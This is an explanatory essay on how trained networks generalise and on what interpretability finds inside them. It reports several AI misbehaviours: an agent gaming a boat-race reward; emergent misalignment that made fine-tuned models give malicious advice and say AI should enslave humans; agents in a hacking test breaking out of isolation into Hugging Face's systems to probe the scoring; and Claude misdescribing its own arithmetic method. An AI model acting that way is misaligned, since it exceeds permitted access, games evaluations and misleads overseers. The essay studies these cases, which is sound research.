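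Some press reports exaggerated the progress between the two models by comparing scores from different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the increase is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize found that Astra's notes described the games in its own compact notation. One line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and the direction it faced. In a separate test where the model could run code, it wrote programs to solve a maze and predict the movements of patrols. A learned network was producing explicit symbols and rules for games that were new to it, although it could draw on the large amount of algebra and code in its training text.

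With OpenAI's memory methods, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network can show intelligence only in the context its designer prepared. The scores don't measure how much Astra's training had prepared it for puzzle games in general, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games' designers chose those goals, so Astra had to work out what they were but did not have to decide what was worth doing.

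## When a trained system generalises differently from what its designers intended

A system that has to work out a goal for itself may settle on the wrong one and pursue it competently. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested in 1988 that such a network might have been using a different definition of the task from its designers all along, but this was hard to check at the time. Researchers now build situations in which two definitions of a task call for different actions, and see which definition fits the system's behaviour.

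### Three ways to get unintended behaviour

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in later use, as in the tank story. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photographs, in which case the most accurate network on this data would have had to use the ink.

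A badly specified objective causes a different problem. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that played a boat-racing game for points. Its designers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets as they reappeared.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this and explained how it differs from training on a bad objective. The boat agent kept scoring well by its designers' chosen measure, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly by its designers' measure once conditions change.

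Goal misgeneralisation, like many shortcuts, arises because more than one rule fits the training data, but the system keeps its skills in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that already knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and kept losing points, although its input included the losses. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as imitating its partner, meaning only that this goal fits the agent's behaviour, not that the agent has a desire or even an internal representation of the goal.

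They found something similar in Gopher, a large language model. Its prompt contained ten examples in which the model evaluated an expression with two unknowns, asking for both values before answering. When the expression was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to complete these levels reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

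Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin is often on the way to the right-hand wall, and a program that chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have slightly affected its behaviour.

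Several wrong goals would explain this behaviour, including moving right and reaching the wall. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which fits the goal of moving right.

The network also contained a critic, a part that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts were trained together on the same reward but generalised wrongly in different ways, so it is too simple to say that the network had a single different definition of the task all along.

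The agent was capable of learning the intended goal. When the designers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy, a proprietary algorithm that used unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two candidate goals. A person could then choose between the goals by comparing two pictures, each showing success at one of them. With that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. In both cases, people had to supply a fact about what they wanted that the original training had left out.

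### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Agents could behave erratically outside their training conditions, or just pursue the last target they were trained on. Brown and Young tested both possibilities in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using 108 agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents were trained on one target, and others on two in succession. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never been targets.

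The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Each object can be given a score, so that the probability of an agent choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, though nothing in the training required this consistency.

Brown and Young then predicted the scores from each agent's training history. In their model, an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the target's features until the target reaches a certain score. Features that are easier for the network to learn get a larger share of the increase.

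Suppose that score is 10, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives 5 to red and 5 to cross. The designers then train the same agent on a red ring. Red already supplies 5, so training adds only 5 more, split equally between red and ring. Red is now at 7.5, ring is at 2.5 and cross is still at 5. The red ring scores 10, as intended, but the red cross scores 12.5. If both are present, the agent will choose the red cross, its old target, about 92% of the time.

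The actual agents showed the tendencies behind this result. They kept the values they had learned for the first target's features, and they learned less about the new target when it shared a feature with the first. The full model used 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

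These results come from toy mazes, with one network design and a single run for each training history, so they may not carry over even to similar agents. In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Networks that agree on the usual test

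Identically trained networks should all learn a shortcut if it is the best way to predict the training data, but they may learn different rules if several predict it well. D'Amour and colleagues call the second case underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back examples similar to the training data but may behave differently on other kinds of examples.

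In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

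D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in ten networks designed to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed only in the random starting weights for their last stage of training, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar types. Fewer test photographs came from the new type, but they found that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference. A hospital that had tested two of these networks only on familiar cameras could have thought they were interchangeable.

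Language provides a more dramatic example. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an early transformer language model, in 100 separate runs to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

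On the usual test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Another test asked, for example, whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Scores on this test ranged from 0% to 66.2%, when guessing would give 50%. The worst networks answered as if a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words. That rule often works in the training data, but it ignores who did what to whom, so "John loves Mary" would imply "Mary loves John".

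The networks seem to have learned two distinct kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the networks relying on shared words and those using grammar occupy separate basins, which are regions of possible weights where errors are low. Moving between them means passing through weights that do the task worse.

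Dreyfus and Dreyfus were right to warn in 1992 that details such as the starting weights could matter this much. But on average, two of the BERT networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of new examples that resembled the training data. Even on the harder test, their scores were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. These experiments justify the brothers' distrust of networks for cases unlike the training data, but not for new cases in general.

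### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the new training data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also answered questions unrelated to programming by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans.

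This happened in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a selected set of questions, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The broad change did not appear when the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer-security class. The assistant's code was the same in both cases, so the insecure code alone cannot have caused the change.

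One type of explanation concerns the character a model adopts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites studies of this type, including *Persona features control emergent misalignment* and *Character as a latent variable in large language models*. A language model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of people, and someone who hides a security flaw in a program is probably malicious. Fine-tuning on such programs may make a malicious voice more likely in general, even though the designers wanted to change only the code the model writes.

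Another explanation is inductive bias. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient way to fit the data than misalignment about one subject. Models learned the narrow version only when the researchers penalised them for changing their behaviour elsewhere. This is consistent with the character explanation, because one general change of voice may take less adjustment than a change with many exceptions.

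Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The pattern of bad answers therefore depended partly on what the model had already learned.

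The effect may also be more fragile than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on a few good examples, but much of this apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The researchers did produce emergent misalignment, but these results are a reason to be cautious about any particular rate or claim of a cure.

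### Intentions and influences

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If so, they went far outside the limits their designers intended in order to learn about a scoring system the designers had created.

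Cases like these can support the conclusion that trained systems are independent of their designers' intentions, though they can also support the opposite conclusion. CoinRun's designers rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but the trained agent ran past it. A designer can choose the data, architecture and reward and still get a system that generalises in ways the designer would reject.

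The other conclusion is that the designers' framing contained more than they noticed. The CoinRun agent's designers also chose where to put the coin, and moving it in a few training levels changed what the agent pursued. The insecure code came with requests that made the assistant look deceptive, and different requests prevented the broad change in behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was drawn to a key even when there was no door to unlock. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and it may have picked this up from text that people other than its designers wrote. Langosco and colleagues had seen a similar habit in a much simpler agent, which they trained to open chests in mazes that had fewer keys than chests. It kept collecting keys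 when it had more than it could use, but that habit came from the mazes its designers had built.

Both conclusions can be true, because a system escapes its designers' intentions whenever it does something they didn't want, even if their choices influenced what it did. Escaping their influence is much harder, since the system would have to behave the same way whatever they had chosen, and none of these systems did.

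But we learn very little about a trained system from the claim that its training influenced it, because after almost any failure someone can find a feature of the data to blame. The claim is more useful if designers can use it to predict the behaviour, as Brown and Young could to some extent in their mazes. Emergent misalignment was much less predictable, and Soligo and colleagues report that the experts they surveyed failed to predict it.

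The BERT experiments also show that designers can influence what a network learns and still be far from controlling it. The designers kept everything the same except the order of the examples and a few random starting weights, and got some networks that used grammar and others that mostly compared words. Nobody chose the second group's rule, and the same design choices also produced the first group, so it would be misleading to call that rule the designers' terms. To get one rule reliably, designers have to find cases where the two rules disagree and add them to the training data, which they can do only for differences they have thought of.

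## What has been found inside trained networks

The usual test couldn't distinguish the BERT networks that used grammar from those that compared words. Test scores also can't show whether a network uses symbols, so researchers have to look inside it. They record the network's activations, work out what its parts seem to compute, and alter those parts to see whether the answers change as expected. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, offers a way to check Newell and Simon's claim that anyone who analyzes a generally intelligent system will find a symbol system.

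### The family-tree network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton examined the hidden units of a network trained on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees contained 104 facts about who is related to whom. The network received a person and a relation, such as "father", and had to switch on the unit for the right relative.

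Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. But the information about each person had to pass through a layer of only six units, which forced the network to represent 24 people with a few shared features. After training on 100 of the facts, one of the six units mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The remaining units were harder to label. The network could complete the four facts left out of training, probably because it had learned features that apply to many people.

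Nobody gave the network these features, which supports the connectionist hope that hidden units can find a useful way to divide up a subject. However, the pattern it found was already implicit in the facts Hinton chose, because facts about fathers and aunts involve generations. He also made that pattern useful to learn by choosing the narrow layer and giving both family trees the same structure, so that anything learned about one could help with the other.

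### Adding on a clock

The best understood learned procedure comes from a network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. An ordinary clock does the same with 12, so 8 + 7 = 3. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

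The trained network turned numbers into rotations. On a 12-hour clock, its method would work like this:

1. Convert each number to an angle, at 30° per hour. That makes 8 into 240° and 7 into 210°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.
2. Add the angles using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0, 1), the cosine and sine of 90°.
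3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The correct answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

A lead of 1 to 0.87 is small, and on a clock with 113 positions the neighbours would score 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied therefore used five clocks that turn at different speeds, or frequencies. To see how a second clock helps, suppose each of its 12 hours is 150°, so that 2 and 4 score −0.87. If we add the scores from both 12-hour clocks, 3 gets 2 and no other number gets more than 1. If all five of the network's clocks counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

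Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores raised its error significantly, while removing everything except the five cut its already tiny error by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from simple trigonometric formulas raised the error by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Few claims about the inside of a network have this much support, although this network was small, did only one task, and took a great deal of manual work to analyse.

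The network didn't learn this method immediately. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. It became accurate on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The rotations had been forming gradually inside the network since about pass 1,400, long before the test scores improved. The sudden improvement came while the network was getting rid of what it had memorised.

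The designers had some influence on this through weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The network did not make the change without it or a similar penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an explanation in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. The explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. But a preference for small weights contains no information about circles, and Nanda and colleagues had to discover the network's method by analysing its internal workings.

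### A second way to add

Networks trained on the same task can learn a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues describe in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). A "pizza" network averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The points for 8 and 7 average to (−0.68, −0.68), in the direction 225°. The points for 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, average to (0.68, 0.68), in the opposite direction. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 fall on this line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the average is on.

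The method fails when two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the clock, such as 12 and 6, because their average is the centre, which lies on every line. With 113 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and give a very faint signal. A pizza network has to make up for this with its other circles. Researchers can also use this weakness to distinguish the two procedures, since the strength of a clock network's signal doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

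Whether these count as two procedures depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that several remainders can together identify a number. In one pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, certain units responded to numbers about four apart. These units narrow the answer only to about every fourth number, but combining groups of units with different spacings can single out one answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that the two designs are closely related, because the pizza pattern is a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped one. It argues that networks trained on this task tend to arrange their outputs in the same way.

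These results help connectionists more than symbolists. Each number is a pattern over many units, and the network multiplies and adds parts of these patterns rather than applying a rule to a token for 8. Yet it adds every pair correctly, and people have often thought only explicit rules could be that reliable. But clock arithmetic has a circular structure that suits continuous quantities like angles. A rule such as "repeat the first word" has no such structure and is a better test of whether networks learn to use variables.

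### Attention heads that work with variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models a task of this kind. A prompt might contain the examples "iac, ilege, iac" and "ptest, yi, ptest", followed by "ks, ixe". The examples have the pattern ABA, so the next item should be "ks". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "ixe". The items were random tokens, so a model couldn't rely on familiar associations between them. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% of these problems right after two examples.

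Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that seem to do the work in turn:

- In the early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** convert a token into a variable, A or B, according to which earlier token it matches.
- In the middle layers, **symbolic induction heads** use the earlier examples to predict which variable comes next.
- In the later layers, **retrieval heads** look up the token that this variable stands for in the current example.

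The main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. Suppose one prompt contains "cat dog cat" (an ABA pattern) and another contains "dog cat cat" (ABB). Both end in "cat", but the last "cat" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If an attention head's output at that word encoded only the word itself, copying the output from one prompt to the other should make no difference. For a small set of heads, copying it pushed the model towards the answer that the other pattern would give, so their output must have encoded something about the word's role.

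As Yang and colleagues switched off the heads that had mattered most in the copying tests, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to do as much damage. They found the same three stages in models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families, but no robust sign of the first stage in the older GPT-2 models, which did the task poorly.

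This is good evidence for variables, although they aren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs kept some information about the particular tokens. However, a decoder trained to read the pattern from these outputs with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate with a completely different set, so part of each output represents the pattern in the same way whatever the tokens are. Yang and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the model more likely carries out an approximate version of these steps, but the later version leaves the question open.

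The three stages also appeared when models solved analogies between strings of letters and between words. But for the word analogies, the heads that mattered most for one kind of problem were often not the ones that mattered for another. Llama seems to use the same general strategy with different parts for different subjects, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a mind to use the same machinery for any content.

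### Where the variables come from

Yang and colleagues wondered whether the transformer's design had made these mechanisms likely. Attention compares tokens, which is useful for detecting matches. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested this by training networks from scratch on a similar task and varying both the data and the architecture.

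They measured the average difference between a network's activations for ABA and ABB examples, added this difference to the activations for a new prompt, and counted how often the network gave the other pattern's answer. This "flip rate" depended on the variety of the training data. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 tokens, and close to 100% with 500 or more. At 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies also developed high flip rates, but only long after they had learned to do the task.

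In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B, so a network could do well by memorizing each token's role. When every token was restricted to one role, networks still scored near the maximum on new problems of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. With 100 tokens, these networks also failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

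The architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that had seemed relevant, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a plain network with no attention, and its flip rate reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as the transformer to master the task.

A network that has learned two patterns needs some internal state that differs between them, so a high flip rate is weaker evidence for symbols than it appears. But being able to do the task doesn't guarantee a high rate, since the 100-token networks could do it and had a low one. The transformers had only the first of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues had found, and used a rotation to apply the pattern to new tokens. Li and Webb say it remains unknown how the plain network does this.

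These experiments count against the view that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to learn abstract rules. Li and Webb chose how varied the training data would be, and this largely determined whether variables appeared, but they didn't tell the network to form variables or which units to use.

### Learning to follow a chain of variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to read short computer programs. A program might include the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and end with a query for the value of z. To answer 8, the network has to follow the chain from z to q to b. Each program had 17 lines, including chains irrelevant to the answer, and the relevant chain was up to four steps long.

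Training went through three stages. At first the network learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right. It then began giving the number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains often started there. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

To trace how the network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied the resulting activations into the original run, one place at a time. If copying changed the answer, that place must have been carrying the number. In many programs, the number moved from line to line along the chain as it passed through the layers. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, so the network did not have a completely separate mechanism for each.

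Wu and colleagues compare this to a computer's memory, where a program can look up whatever is stored under a name. The transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it from layer to layer, and they found that it stores values and variable names in different parts of these lists. Swapping only the part for values changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87.08% of the time. The network learned to bind variables through training, whereas Smolensky designed his tensor products by hand.

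The network kept its earlier shortcut, however. If the answer was on the first line, it usually still sent that number straight to the end. The chain-following mechanism took over when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. For chains of four steps, Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway, although the network still answered correctly. Each step seems to use one or two of the network's 12 layers, so it would probably run out of layers on a much longer chain, whereas a conventional program can repeat the same lookup as often as necessary.

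### Implementing or approximating

Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between implementing traditional symbol systems and doing without symbols, but say that researchers need to better understand when one system implements another. A network might not use a pattern that correlates with a variable, so finding such a pattern isn't enough to show that the network implements a symbol system.

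Chalmers's idea of a complete redescription suggests a stricter test. Someone would write a symbolic program and match each of its symbols to a state of the network. Changing one of those states should then affect the network's answer in the same way that changing the matching symbol affects the program's answer, even for combinations the network has never processed. Nothing in the network that the program leaves out should affect the network's answer, except for occasional faults.

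A network can have occasional faults and still implement a symbol system, since computers have faults too. The voltages in a chip are never exactly right, but its circuits push them back towards 0 or 1 at every step, so small errors don't build up. This is why we say a chip implements a program, although its physics only approximates one. If a network's variables keep traces of particular words and those traces affect later steps, the network only approximates a symbol system, in a stronger sense than the chip approximates a program, because what a symbol stands for can interfere with the rule.

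By this standard, neither of the networks that use variables clearly qualifies. Llama's variables contain some information about the tokens, and it would take further experiments to find out whether this information ever changes an answer. Wu and colleagues' network has a shortcut that a chain-following program would not have. Between 8% and 13% of their swaps also failed, perhaps partly because they hadn't located the right activations exactly. The clock network comes much closer to a complete redescription, but the description uses sines and cosines.

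Vegner and colleagues write that a model with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The clock network isn't a clear example, because it represents 8 the same way whatever number is added to it. But it shows that a network can have consistent parts and reliable behaviour without explicit rules for manipulating tokens. The findings from Llama are more favourable to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model learned something like variables without anyone building them in. Those variables are imperfect, which also fits Smolensky's view that symbolic rules are good approximations to what a network does.

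### How a language model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two routes running in parallel, unlike any method taught in school. One estimates the size of the answer and gives something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

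The last-digit route is quite close to a symbolic rule. It applies whatever the tens digits are, and the same feature was active in other settings, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal volume. The estimate is much more like the intuition Smolensky described. One calculation can therefore contain both a rule for discrete digits and an approximate quantity.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in its training text, but the researchers found the model using a different method. A model's fluent description of a rule is therefore poor evidence that it follows the rule. People may likewise justify an intuitive answer with textbook steps they didn't use.

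In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace of verbalisable representations, internal states that a model can put into words. If only part of a model's computation passes through such a workspace, the model could report some steps accurately and have to make up a plausible account of the rest, as Claude seems to have done with its sum. A state that a model can name is a natural candidate for a symbol, but by Chalmers's criterion we would also need to know whether the model computes with that state as a unit or with the many numbers that make it up.

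### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict something very accurately without having learned the law behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave an example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict their future positions well. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should have been easy to adapt to predicting forces.

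After some further training on forces, the network predicted them poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best matched those predictions. It found complicated formulas that made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb for its task rather than a single law.

This is a good warning against inferring understanding from accuracy, but the designers had trained the network only to predict positions. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses almost eighty years before Newton explained them, and his description was enough to predict where a planet would be. A network that learned a similar description would have done what its training rewarded. The experiment also tests what a network tends to learn next, so it doesn't completely rule out that the network contained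 some trace of the law that the further training failed to use.

The clock network found a compact general method, perhaps because weight decay favoured one and a memorised table would have failed on new sums. The orbit network could do well on new orbits without one. Whether training finds the underlying rule seems to depend on whether something simpler would be good enough, which designers influence by choosing the task and the test.

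### The same picture from different networks

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network may perform perfectly and still be disorderly inside. They studied small networks that draw a picture by computing each point's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

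The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures in very different ways. In a network that someone had bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the picture. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's way of representing the picture a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles a single idea, such as the symmetry of the skull, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

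They suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it could limit how well those models generalise, learn new things or create anything original. If they are right, a language model could pass every test of systematic behaviour and still lack the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such behaviour required. But they present this as a hypothesis, and their direct evidence comes from networks that each learned to draw one picture. In the skull picture, the mouth never moves, so nothing in training pushed the network to represent it separately from the rest of the skull. A language model has to use the same words and ideas in many combinations, and in Li and Webb's experiments, that kind of variety led networks to develop reusable variables.

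## Whether interpretability finds the network's concepts or the investigator's

The weight that opened the mouth in Kumar and colleagues' skull picture was easy to name. Most of what happens inside a network has no obvious name, but a determined investigator can usually find one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised this problem in 1988, when researchers had just begun to label hidden units.

### Features with invented names

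Hinton's family-tree network did not persuade the Dreyfus brothers, who thought he had picked a subject that human features were bound to fit. Calculations with his model also suggested that, from some starting weights, it learned its associations without obviously using features such as generation and nationality.

The brothers then argued that an investigator can describe *any* successfully trained network in terms of features. Suppose every unit is either on or off. A unit in the first hidden layer comes on for a certain set of input patterns, including some that never occurred in training. If we invent a name for that set, we can say the unit detects the feature with that name. Units in the next layer detect combinations of these features, and so on up to the output. The brothers called them "highly abstract features". Since we can do this for every such network, it doesn't show that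 the features belong to the real structure of the subject.

Further training may also change what a feature detects. In the hand-built XOR network, the "any" unit fires for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If training on one more example raised its threshold from 1 to 1.1, it would fire only for (1, 1), and we would have to rename it "both".

This second point is weaker than the first. People revise their concepts too, and a child who learns that whales aren't fish already had a concept of fish. The point also applies better to small networks of on-off units than to large modern ones, in which one example usually changes each weight only slightly.

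To show that a feature is the network's concept rather than the investigator's, we would need more evidence than our ability to name it. Most of the features should reappear when someone repeats the analysis from a different random start. The same method should do clearly worse on an untrained network. Altering a feature should change the network's behaviour in a way that investigators predicted, and predictions based on rival descriptions of the feature should be less accurate.

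### Asking about one concept at a time

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To look for parts of speech, for example, they collect activations for thousands of words, label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and train the probe to predict the labels. The investigator chooses the concept and the labels, so a probe can't find a concept that nobody thought of.

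A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict it. If, for example, the first probe scores 95% on parts of speech and the second scores 90% on the arbitrary labels, most of the first probe's success could come from memorising words. A score of 50% on the arbitrary labels would instead suggest that the activations made parts of speech especially easy to read.

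Research on the board game Othello shows how an investigator can start with slightly the wrong concept. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves, then tried to read the board position from its activations. Linear probes did badly at identifying whether each square held a black or a white piece, although more complicated probes succeeded. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well when trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. That distinction makes sense for the network because it has to predict moves for both sides. The investigators supplied both pairs of labels, but the network's activations fitted one pair much better than the other.

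### Three features in two dimensions

Other tools try to find features without a predefined list of concepts. Many rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

Two units can store three features in this way, using the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Several features are stored at once by adding their directions. A feature is read by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

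| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, treating negative readings as 0 gives the right answer. With two features, both readings fall to half strength, and with all three, the stored numbers are the same as if there were none. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. It can also make single units hard to interpret. The first unit's value is −0.5 for both B and C, so distinguishing them requires the second unit.

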